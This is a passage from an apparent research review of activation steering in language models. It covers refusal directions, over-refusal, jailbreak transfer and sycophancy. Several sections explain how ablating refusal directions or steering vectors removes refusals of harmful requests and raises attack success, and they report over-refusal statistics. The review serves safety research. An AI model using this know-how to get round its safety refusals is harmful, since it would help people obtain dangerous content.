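Such inputs may not be rare. For each of seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues took the 100 features that differed most between positive and negative prompts. Between 44 and 58 of them were more active on the negative prompts, including 47 for refusal. So about half of a vector's largest effects on features may be to turn them down, which can work only where those features are active. Where they are inactive, we would expect steering to be weaker, but it would reverse only if the opposite feature worked against the intended behaviour. Mayne and colleagues argue this but leave testing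 it to future research.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) propose a related explanation that also doesn't depend on hidden subgroups. They studied four behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Using second derivatives, they identified 15 "sharp" directions, in which the model's response to a change in the steering vector curves most strongly. The pooled vector's component along these directions makes up only 1% to 5% of its squared length, but they argue that later layers amplify this component by amounts that vary erratically between inputs. When they steered with this component alone, the behaviour reversed on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, layer and behaviour.

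Those rates fit the explanation less well than they seem to. An erratic effect should reverse the behaviour on roughly half of the inputs. For refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, the reversal rate was 100% at all three layers tested, so the sharp part had a consistent effect there, in the wrong direction. Removing the sharp part from the pooled vector is a promising correction, because it improved open-ended answers in all 25 conditions that Azizi and colleagues compared. But it barely changed their next-token measurements, which are the kind that Tan, Braun and their colleagues used to identify anti-steerable inputs. The experiment therefore does not show that sharp directions cause those reversals.

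### Results that separate the explanations

Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, five worked examples and an answer letter at the end. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever vector Braun used, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. The correlations across individual inputs were much more mixed. The effects of vectors from worked examples alone even correlated negatively with those of many other vectors, so the same input can respond well to one vector for a trait and badly to another.

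This counts against the idea that anti-steerable inputs simply belong to a fixed group, since an input's group should not depend on the wording of the training prompts. The starting activation cannot be the whole explanation either, because Braun used the same test prompt format throughout, so each input had the same starting activation for every vector. A push towards a letter could easily produce the pattern. Two vectors with f = 2 and f = −2 would have the same average slope, but each would harm the half of the questions that the other helps. Real groups could still play a part, because different training prompts might produce vectors that favour different groups.

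Tan and colleagues changed the starting activation more directly, though their aim was to test how well vectors transfer. They added sentences such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans" to the system prompt or the user's message, then steered with a vector from a different prompt setting. Steering was weaker on average, but datasets that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy to steer, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the model's unsteered answers differed more between the two settings (correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen).

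The starting activation may therefore modestly influence a dataset's average. But the added sentences also change the vector that a researcher would extract in the new setting, so the experiment does not isolate the activation's effect. An average can also hide individual inputs on which the vector has the opposite effect.

Geometry also limits when hidden groups can explain reversal. If each group responds along its own vector, two groups can make nearly half of the inputs anti-steerable only if their vectors are more than 90 degrees apart and clearly unequal in length. The distribution of lengths in Braun has a single peak and so shows no sign of two groups with different lengths, though noise could hide them.

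To test the effect of the answer format directly, a researcher could present each question twice, with the options swapped. Averaging the two slopes cancels any constant push towards a letter, so a question whose average was still negative would need another explanation. For yes-or-no questions, the researcher would also have to negate the statement so that the opposite word showed the trait. The measurements at seven multipliers could then help detect overshooting. If a question's m rises and then falls as the multiplier grows, the vector has probably moved the activation too far, whereas a steady fall over the whole range suggests that the direction is wrong for that question.

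## Is refusal one mechanism or several?

A language model may refuse because a request is dangerous, because the request leaves out something the model needs, or because the user has asked for its hidden instructions. In 2024, refusal seemed to have a single direction in a model's activations, but researchers have since found many more. The evidence best fits a model that detects different reasons for refusing, decides whether to refuse through a largely shared process, and then words the refusal to suit the reason. The shared decision has the least direct evidence of these three steps.

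### The single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means at every layer and at every token position after the instruction, then kept the vector that worked best on validation prompts. Ablating this vector sharply reduced refusal of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, with the vector added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

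The direction was therefore necessary and sufficient for these refusals. But all the prompts on the refused side were harmful requests, so the result may not extend to refusals for other reasons. The method also selected one vector per model, with no search for a second. Because the models refused nearly all the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, the vector could encode harm, refusal or both.

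### How several directions can lead to one decision

Suppose the later layers refuse whenever an activation's component along one direction w, of length one, is high enough. Dangerous requests and incomplete requests both raise that component by 1, but each kind also adds a part of its own, which the decision ignores:

v(dangerous) = w + s₁

v(incomplete) = w + s₂

If s₁ and s₂ both have length ℓ and are perpendicular to w and to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is c = 1/(1 + ℓ²). Adding either vector raises the refusal signal by exactly 1, no matter how low the cosine is.

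Ablation behaves differently. Ablating v(dangerous) removes the whole signal from an activation that contains v(dangerous), but only a fraction c of the signal from one that contains v(incomplete).

| Cosine between the two vectors | Signal added by either vector | Signal left in the other kind after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 90% |

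A model with one decision mechanism can look as if it has two, because ablating each direction stops the corresponding kind of refusal and leaves the other mostly intact. Low cosine similarity between the directions and these selective effects are good evidence that the inputs to the decision differ, but they don't establish whether there is more than one decision mechanism.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found cones of refusal directions. A cone is the set of all combinations

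r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested them by ablation. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions were weak in the larger cones. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, bigger models supported cones with more dimensions.

Finding five perpendicular directions that all affect refusal does not show that refusal has five mechanisms, because a single decision direction w can produce the same result. We can choose five perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with w. Any combination of them with non-negative weights lies in a cone around w and has a cosine between 0.45 and 1 with it, so adding that combination raises the refusal signal. The lowest cosine falls from 0.71 with two vectors to 0.45 with five,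 which would explain why the weakest directions got worse as the cone gained dimensions.

The ablation results are harder to explain this way. If the activation lies along w, removing one of the five edge vectors leaves 80% of the signal. That loss might be enough to bring the signal below a threshold, or repeating the ablation at every layer might compound it. Five independent mechanisms would explain the results even less well, because if each could cause refusal alone, disabling one would leave four others to do it. Ablating one direction should work only if refusal depends on all five, perhaps as successive steps or as contributions to one total.

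Wollschläger and colleagues also found that ablating one direction can change how strongly activations in later layers point along another, even when the two directions are perpendicular. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions had more effect than ablating one.

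Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms drive refusal. But their criterion concerns how the directions affect each other, so two directions could satisfy it even if the same later components respond to both. They acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Their prompts were divided only into harmful and harmless, so the dimensions of a cone do not correspond to known kinds of request.

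### Judging harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal, which the original contrast had combined. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers that follow the instruction. They also included harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused.

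Zhao and colleagues report that activations for harmful requests the model accepted were closer to those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Similarly, refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of only about 0.1, yet adding either to the activations for a harmless request can cause a refusal.

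To tell the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers asked the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence, because the answer was already "No" and models also use that word to refuse. A request about making a bomb is a better test. The model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", which is the opposite of what a harmfulness direction should do.

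In an online discussion of their work, Zhao and colleagues accept that their refusal direction may produce refusal words without a true decision to decline. If so, the direction belongs partly to the wording stage.

These experiments separate two stages of one process rather than two parallel ways to refuse. Groups could still matter at the first stage. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, which analyzes how harmfulness directions develop during the training of Olmo 3 7B, similarly found that the subcategories of harm do not converge on one direction, though they share a structured space.

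The link between the stages may also vary by model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. In a comparison of four models, refusal depended on harm in two, although the evidence for one of these was only correlational. Refusal depended on broader moral content in the third model, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

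### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues studied more than harmful requests. Some of their 11 sets concern crime, hate speech or professional advice. Others contain requests that are incomplete, that have no definite answer, that the model cannot fulfil, or that treat the model as a person. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the 11 directions ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and XSTest) to 0.92 (crime and hate speech). Clustering the directions gave one group for safety and content policy and another for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Directions from separate samples of the same kind had an average cosine of at least 0.97, so these differences are not sampling noise. Subject matter does not fully explain them either, because every set covered many topics.

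However, the typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are poor evidence of a common refusal component, because ten of the 11 directions start from the same pool of benign prompts. If the average activations for two kinds of refusal and for the benign prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two directions would be 60 degrees and the cosine 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

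Steering gives better evidence that the directions share something, because every direction raised refusal of harmful and benign prompts together, like what Joad and colleagues call a single control knob. At the highest strength, Gemma refused nearly everything, so the similarity between directions there is not informative. At lower strengths, the safety directions had the same effect with weaker steering. At strengths where Gemma refused about two thirds of benign prompts, directions from both clusters produced 95% to 100% refusal on the prompts it should refuse. But even the weakest steering produced rates of about 90% or higher on those prompts, which left little room for the directions to differ.

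Llama 3 8B Instruct had more room. The table shows its refusal rates at a moderate strength (α = 1).

| Direction added | Prompts it should refuse | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 26% |
| Seven related to safety, including XSTest | 56–60% | 30–33% |
| Four for unclear or unsupported requests | 46–55% | 30–34% |

The two groups of directions caused about the same amount of over-refusal, but the safety directions increased appropriate refusal more. Each rate is based on 100 prompts, so small gaps could be chance. Even so, the trade-off between appropriate refusal and over-refusal seems only roughly the same for every direction.

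The directions differed more in how the model refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own nature or limitations in every refusal, while the general safety direction made it cite safety or ethics every time. The difference was less clear in the other models. In Llama and Qwen, the first of these directions most often produced refusals about safety.

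The ablation results fit the one-decision model but don't establish it, because separate mechanisms would produce a similar pattern. When Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction in Gemma, the other safety-related kinds of refusal kept 0% to 15% of their refusals. The directions for those kinds have cosines of 0.51 to 0.73 with the general safety direction. The four remaining kinds, with cosines of 0.13 to 0.31, kept 34% to 45%.

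A second set of ablations is less consistent. In Gemma, one direction built from general safety prompts removed 2% of refusals, while another built from the same source dataset removed 76%. This gap is hard to explain if there is a single well-defined safety direction. Joad and colleagues also treat the broad effect of a direction built from all 11 kinds as evidence of a shared component. In their summary, they report that this direction removed 70% to 87% of refusals across three models, but the averages in their detailed results are only 35% to 46%.

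### Shared and specific features

Two directions with a low cosine similarity may still share important components. Researchers can look for these with sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct the model's activations accurately while keeping nearly all features at zero. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B has 16,384 features, of which about 91 are active at a typical token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

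For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features whose activity most distinguished refused prompts from answered benign ones. At layer 20, 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. Two random lists of that length would share about 61 features.

They call this a shared core, but the count probably overstates its size. Each list has 1,000 features, but only about 91 are active at once, so many of the listed features may have barely differed in activity between the two sets. If the sorting software ordered these near-ties the same way each time, the same features would fill the bottom of every list.

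Steering with far fewer features gives stronger support. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the top ten features for each kind and added the average to the activations. This generally increased Gemma's refusal of both sorts of prompt, as the full directions had, while random features had much weaker effects.

Other features were specific to one or a few kinds. Hate speech prompts activated features for harassment and ridicule, while unsupported requests activated features for transcribing audio or drawing pictures. These features reflect what the user asked for, much like the parts s₁ and s₂ in the simple model. These labels call for caution, because one feature was labeled "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts but had a label about missing input on the combined data.

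*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with tighter controls. It compares refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals due to danger, using matched prompt sets and controlled training to remove differences in content and training history. The study describes both types as starting from a shared commitment to refuse, which the model then makes specific to the type.

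### Harm-based and self-reference refusals

The clearest case for separate mechanisms comes from *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of dangerous requests with its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

For each kind, they switched off 250 associated autoencoder features and counted how often the model still refused. They did not ablate the directions themselves.

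| Features switched off | Dangerous requests refused | Self-reference questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with danger | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Switching off random features changed nothing. But these rates come from a classifier that detects typical refusal phrases, run on at most 20 prompts of each kind. When a language model graded compliance from 0 to 5, switching off the danger features raised compliance with dangerous requests by 0.85 points (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). For the self-reference features, the rise was only 0.20 points (−0.15 to 0.55). Many formal refusals had become evasive answers that still withheld the information, so on this measure the self-reference features affected the wording more clearly than whether the model complied.

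Khindkar and Povarova considered whether refusal uses separate circuits or separate detectors that feed a shared circuit. They favour separate circuits because the effects appeared at different depths. Switching off danger features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layer 20, while the self-reference effect was small at every layer tested.

But separate detectors could also operate at different depths. At layer 31, switching off danger features also increased compliance with self-reference questions, by 0.65 points (0.05 to 1.35). The most prominent danger features at that layer concerned apologies and warnings, while those at earlier layers concerned procedures and chemicals. We would expect this late overlap if the two kinds of refusal share their final steps.

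Another experiment shows how much a refusal direction can affect the wording of refusals. When Khindkar and Povarova added the danger direction to self-reference questions, the model still refused over 80% of them but gave different reasons. For example, when asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the model now declined to provide information that could harm others. The rate of words and phrases from a safety list rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. Part of the increase came from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were on the list. Adding the self-reference direction to dangerous requests had a much smaller effect.

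A pooled vector made mostly from dangerous requests could therefore make the model give the wrong reason for other refusals, even if it increased refusal for every kind of request. For example, a user who asked an incomplete question would get a warning about harm instead of a request for the missing detail.

### The refusal circuit

Tracing which components carry a vector's effect is a more direct way to look for a shared mechanism. Cheng and colleagues compared three refusal vectors and found that they had low cosine similarity to one another but worked through largely the same connections. In each of three small models, about 10% of the connections in the layers they examined were enough to recover 85% of the difference-of-means vector's effect.

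They also tested how the vector affects attention. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to copy from them. Blocking the vector's effect on the choice of tokens reduced steering performance by about 9% on average, while blocking its effect on the copied information reduced it by 64%. Refusal steering thus mostly changes what information the heads copy, and has little effect on which tokens they draw on.

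Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of each vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of its effect. The important numbers overlapped between training methods more than chance would predict. Vectors with different directions can act through one mechanism because they share a small part that the later layers use. Their low cosines come largely from parts that matter less.

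All three vectors concern refusal of harmful requests, though, and a vector for incomplete requests might use other connections.

### Transfer between types of jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that the model answers it. If different jailbreaks defeated different refusal mechanisms, countering one type should do little against the others. In *Jailbreak steering generalization*, Ball and Panickssery (2024) tested this in four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built a vector for each jailbreak type from the difference between disguised and plain versions of the same requests.

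The activation differences formed clusters by jailbreak style, such as fictional settings or assigned personas. Yet steering with a vector from one cluster also helped prevent jailbreaks from others, so the clusters did not need entirely separate corrections. Ball and Panickssery call the evidence for a common mechanism preliminary. The vectors might also share something less specific, such as the difference between an elaborate prompt and a plain one.

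They found that jailbreaks weakened a harmfulness direction by the end of the instruction, but how much it weakened did not clearly predict how well a jailbreak worked. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress both. Jailbreaks may therefore act at more than one stage of the same process, in which case a correction at a later stage could work against several types of jailbreak.

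Repeating Cheng and colleagues' tracing with Joad and colleagues' 11 vectors would directly test whether different kinds of refusal share a decision. If the vectors for crime and for incomplete requests worked through the same connections, and blocking those connections stopped both from causing refusal, the two kinds of refusal would share a mechanism from that layer onwards. If blocking one vector's connections left the other's effect intact, refusal would have at least two mechanisms, and a single pooled vector could easily strengthen one but not the other.

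## Can one vector reduce over-refusal without weakening safety?

A single vector can reduce over-refusal, such as refusing to translate a sentence about poison. In ordinary tests, the steered model usually still refuses plainly harmful requests. But when researchers disguise the harmful requests, it answers more of them than the unsteered model does. Hidden subgroups could be part of the reason, because over-refusals seem to differ from task to task. The evidence is stronger for the simpler explanation that a direction lowering over-refusal also lowers refusal in general.

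### Mixed groups and overlapping concepts

A pooled vector can do harm because its training examples mix several groups, in which case a separate vector for each group would help.

A single vector can also do harm when over-refusal and proper refusal depend partly on the same internal signal. A vector that changes one will then change the other, even if every training example is of the same kind. Splitting the data doesn't help in this case, because each group's vector would still contain the shared signal.

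Suppose a model refuses whenever a refusal signal reaches 2, and steering subtracts 1 from the signal.

| Request | Signal before | Signal after | Response after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 5 | 4 | refuses |
| Harmless but alarming | 2.5 | 1.5 | answers |
| Harmful, disguised by an attack | 2.5 | 1.5 | answers |

This model has one signal and no groups. A developer who tested only plainly harmful requests would conclude that steering had not weakened safety, even though the steered model now answers disguised harmful requests.

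### Over-refusal in different tasks

The main case for mixed groups comes from *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026). The study gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decrypting ciphers, and answering questions from a supplied text. Each prompt applied a task to a passage that could be innocuous, alarming or openly harmful. For example, judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" is harmless, so refusing counts as over-refusal. GPT-4o classified the model's responses.

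At each layer, they computed two differences of means from activations at the final token:

harmful-refusal direction = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

over-refusal direction = mean(harmless, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

They also computed over-refusal directions for each task separately.

In the middle layers, the activations clustered by task, and over-refused requests lay inside their task's cluster, close to the requests the model answered. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, peaked at 0.45 when activations were grouped by task. Within a task, it reached only 0.17 when they were grouped by whether the model refused or answered. But all the prompts for a task share an instruction template, so we would expect them to cluster regardless of how refusal works. A linear classifier could already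 identify the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer.

Maskey and colleagues measured dimensionality in two ways. First, they counted how many principal components account for 80% of the variance in the activations of refused requests. Over-refusals needed more components than harmful refusals. This count reflects every difference among the requests, such as task and subject matter, so it is weak evidence about refusal itself.

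The second measure is more relevant. It shows how much of the whole set of directions computed for the tasks a single best direction can capture. For this measure, Maskey and colleagues extended the data to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts and added two models.

| Model | Harmful refusals captured by one direction | Over-refusals captured by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
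| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

On Llama, harmful refusals share a direction across tasks much more than over-refusals do. The gap is small on the other two models, and Maskey and colleagues consider the over-refusal result established only on Llama.

Even Llama's over-refusals have something in common. Only six of the twelve tasks produced more than three over-refusals. Six perpendicular directions of equal length would give a share of 17%, while a share of 46.9% corresponds to six directions with pairwise cosines of about 0.36.

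Sampling noise may also explain part of the gap. Five of those six tasks had only 11 to 18 over-refusals each, and the over-refusal vectors were much shorter than the harmful-refusal vector. The same random error changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one, so the short vectors would appear less aligned even if their true directions were the same. Comparing two vectors built from separate halves of each task's examples would show how large this effect is.

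The over-refusal direction also overlaps heavily with the harmful-refusal direction. In the twelve-task data, their cosine similarity was 0.67 on Llama and 0.90 on Gemma. At 0.90, removing one direction almost unavoidably removes most of the other.

### Global and task-specific corrections

Maskey and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing over-refusal in Llama. One ablated the harmful-refusal direction on every prompt, while the other steered each task with its own direction.

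| Requests | Refused before | After global ablation | After task-specific steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (over-refusal) | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Harmful | 65% | 20% | 30% |

Global ablation lowered over-refusal by 30 percentage points and refusal of harmful requests by 45, so it weakened safety more than it reduced over-refusal. Task-specific steering was more precise, with drops of 55 and 35 points respectively, but the model still stopped refusing more than half of the harmful requests it had refused before. The rates come from single runs, without error estimates.

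Global ablation removed the direction for refusing harmful requests, not a pooled over-refusal vector, so its result is not evidence that a pooled vector fails where group vectors succeed. We would expect it to remove refusals of harmful requests. More surprisingly, it also removed more than half of the over-refusals, which supports the idea that the two kinds of refusal overlap. To test for mixed groups, a researcher would have to average the over-refusal directions across tasks and apply the resulting vector in the same way as the task-specific ones.

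The two corrections also differed in other ways. *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) introduced the task-specific method, which compares a prompt's activations with stored averages to identify the task. It steers only if the match is good and the developer has listed that task as harmless. At about four layers, it then shifts the activations from the average for the task's refused prompts towards the average for its answered prompts. The gain in precision could therefore come from the choice of direction or from not steering other prompts.

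An experiment in *SafeConstellations* comes closer to the missing comparison. On 270 test prompts, the full method cut Llama's over-refusal from 17.8% to 4.8% and left its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, at 46.6%. Without task-specific steering, over-refusal fell only to 16.7%, and the MMLU score dropped to 39.2%. A stronger version cut over-refusal to 7.0%, but the MMLU score was 43.7% and some answers were garbled.

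These results favour separate directions for separate tasks. But the version without tasks evidently steered the exam questions too, while the full method probably did not, which would explain the difference in MMLU scores even if the directions were the same. The silhouette scores are similarly weak evidence for separate directions. Refused and answered requests separated better within sentiment analysis or translation (about 0.13 to 0.16 in the relevant layers) than across the pooled tasks (0.08 to 0.10). Pooling adds variation between tasks, which reduces the separation even if refusal shifts the activations in the same direction in every task.

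The restriction to harmless tasks may also explain why task-specific steering weakened safety. In the five-task data, Maskey, Dras and Naseem list 66 refusals of harmful text under sentiment analysis and translation, both on the list of harmless tasks, so the method would steer those prompts too. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse to translate a harmful text, so some of the refusals that steering removed may have been unnecessary.

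### Single vectors under attack

*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) tries more directly to reduce over-refusal with one vector. It computes a false-refusal vector f by subtracting activations on ordinary harmless requests from activations on harmless but alarming ones. It computes a true-refusal vector t the same way, using harmful requests in place of the alarming ones. It then removes the overlap with t from f and ablates only the remaining part, which is perpendicular to t.

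In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) tested this orthogonalised vector and four other methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their difference-of-means vector also had a safeguard, because the examples it steered towards included refusals of harmful requests. They measured safety on harmful requests both with and without attack prompts. The table gives changes in percentage points, with safety defined as 1 minus a classifier's harmfulness score.

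| Model | Vector | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Difference of means | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Orthogonalised | +9 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Difference of means | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Orthogonalised | +7 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | +32 | −8 | −15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Orthogonalised | +28 | +1 | −9 |
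| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | +18 | +4 | −16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Orthogonalised | +9 | +4 | −10 |

Safety on plain requests changed little, while safety under attack fell in every row. (Goyal and Daumé III also describe the losses on Llama 3.1 8B as 35% to 55%, which is relative to an unsteered score of 0.55. In percentage points, they are 19 to 30 across the five methods.)

The pattern matches the toy model with a single refusal signal. When Goyal and Daumé III plotted the activations in two dimensions, disguised harmful requests lay much closer to harmless ones than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer borderline requests would therefore also make it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken safety most under attack.

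Orthogonalising helped somewhat, with an average loss under attack of 14 points compared with about 19 for the difference of means. However, the orthogonalised vector also reduced over-refusal less in three of the four models, and the researchers ablated it instead of adding it, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to removing the overlap. The experiment provides little evidence about mixed groups, since nobody divided the over-refusals by kind. The safeguards did not cover disguised harmful requests, because the training data contained none.

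### Vectors for unrelated behaviours

If concepts often overlap, vectors built for purposes unrelated to refusal should sometimes affect safety too. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a vector for answering in JSON lowered refusal of harmful requests by 2 to 15 percentage points in three models, without any attack.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness with contrastive activation addition. It then measured the attack success rate, the share of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

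Depending on the trait and the model, steering with a multiplier of 1.5 raised the rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but they are differences between the steered and unsteered rates. Without attack prompts, the change was usually under 15 points.

Li and colleagues attribute the changes to overlap with the refusal direction. For the attack with the clearest effect, a vector's cosine with that direction correlated with its effect on attack success at −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

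Over-refusal changed along with safety. The self-awareness vector, which points away from refusal, made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, made them refuse many more. Joad and colleagues found the same link with their refusal directions at every steering strength.

To test whether each vector's component along the refusal direction caused the change in attack success, Li and colleagues removed that component before adding the vector. This reduced the effect by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. The component therefore causes only a small part of the damage, although the cosine predicts the damage well. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Both suggestions concern overlap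 between concepts, and the audit did not include a search for groups within each trait's dataset.

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, covers a wider range of side effects. They steered three main models with five methods to suppress refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets in nine areas. Their score for side effects is

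√(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

over all datasets outside the steered area. Because it squares the changes, it counts improvements as well as harm.

Performance on social behaviours such as sycophancy fell most, by up to 76%. Suppressing refusal lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in one model and to the right in another, while reasoning barely changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against one type of hallucination also left the model partly compliant with harmful requests. This happened even when the researchers steered only prompts whose activations matched a stored condition, a restriction that reduced side effects in most other cases.

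Siu and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts overlap and steering one moves others that share its direction. They left out steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Their results therefore show how far side effects can spread, but don't measure the trade-off between over-refusal and safety.

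### Removing the part that weakens safety

Since removing the known refusal direction does so little, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for a better direction to remove. They remove each steering vector's component along a learned direction and scale the result back to the original length. They look for the direction that best preserves refusal of harmful prompts, including prompts with three kinds of attack. The model's answers must also stay close to those it gives with the original vector, and refusal of harmless prompts must not rise.

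They tested vectors for corrigibility (acceptance of correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives attack success rates averaged over these traits and seven test conditions, three of which used attacks absent from training.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
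| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The edited vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of the original effect on the intended behaviour. This is the best evidence that overlapping concepts cause much of the harm, because the edit changed one component of each vector without changing its training data.

However, besides removing a harmful part, the edit must have made the vectors strengthen refusal on both Qwen models, because attacks succeeded less often with the edited vectors than with no steering. The two constraints kept this from causing too much refusal of harmless prompts. When Li and Kasneci dropped both constraints for one vector on Llama, refusal of harmless prompts rose by 50 percentage points.

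They also tried removing two, four or eight directions at once, and found that removing just one gave the best balance. This doesn't show that the safety problem has a single dimension, because removing any set of directions from a single steering vector subtracts one vector, and removing only that vector's direction gives the same result. The differences they measured must therefore come from how well each search worked. The learned directions for different traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84, so each steering vector needed its own correction.

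Li and Kasneci's results on Llama suggest that editing a vector made to reduce over-refusal, which they did not try, would be harder than editing the vectors they used. With a multiplier of 1, their original vectors happened to lower refusal of harmless but alarming requests by 2.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Editing the vectors to restore safety undid most of this improvement. The largest remaining reduction was 1.8 points, and refusal rose slightly for one trait. A vector meant to reduce over-refusal would need to preserve the improvement, so the search would have to trade it directly against safety.

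## Is sycophancy one behaviour inside the model?

Sycophancy datasets mix flattery, deference to opinions and agreement with false claims. Flattery seems to have its own direction. Agreement with a false claim and agreement with a true one also have different directions in the middle layers, but a general agreement signal combined with a general truth signal could produce that difference. Finer divisions hold only in some models or rest on weaker evidence.

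### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviours using simple arithmetic and factual statements. Suppose a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. Answering 5 is sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, answering 6 would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is flattery of the user, such as calling a maths professor brilliant for asking about 18 − 12. The researchers varied praise independently of whether the user was right. They kept only questions the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

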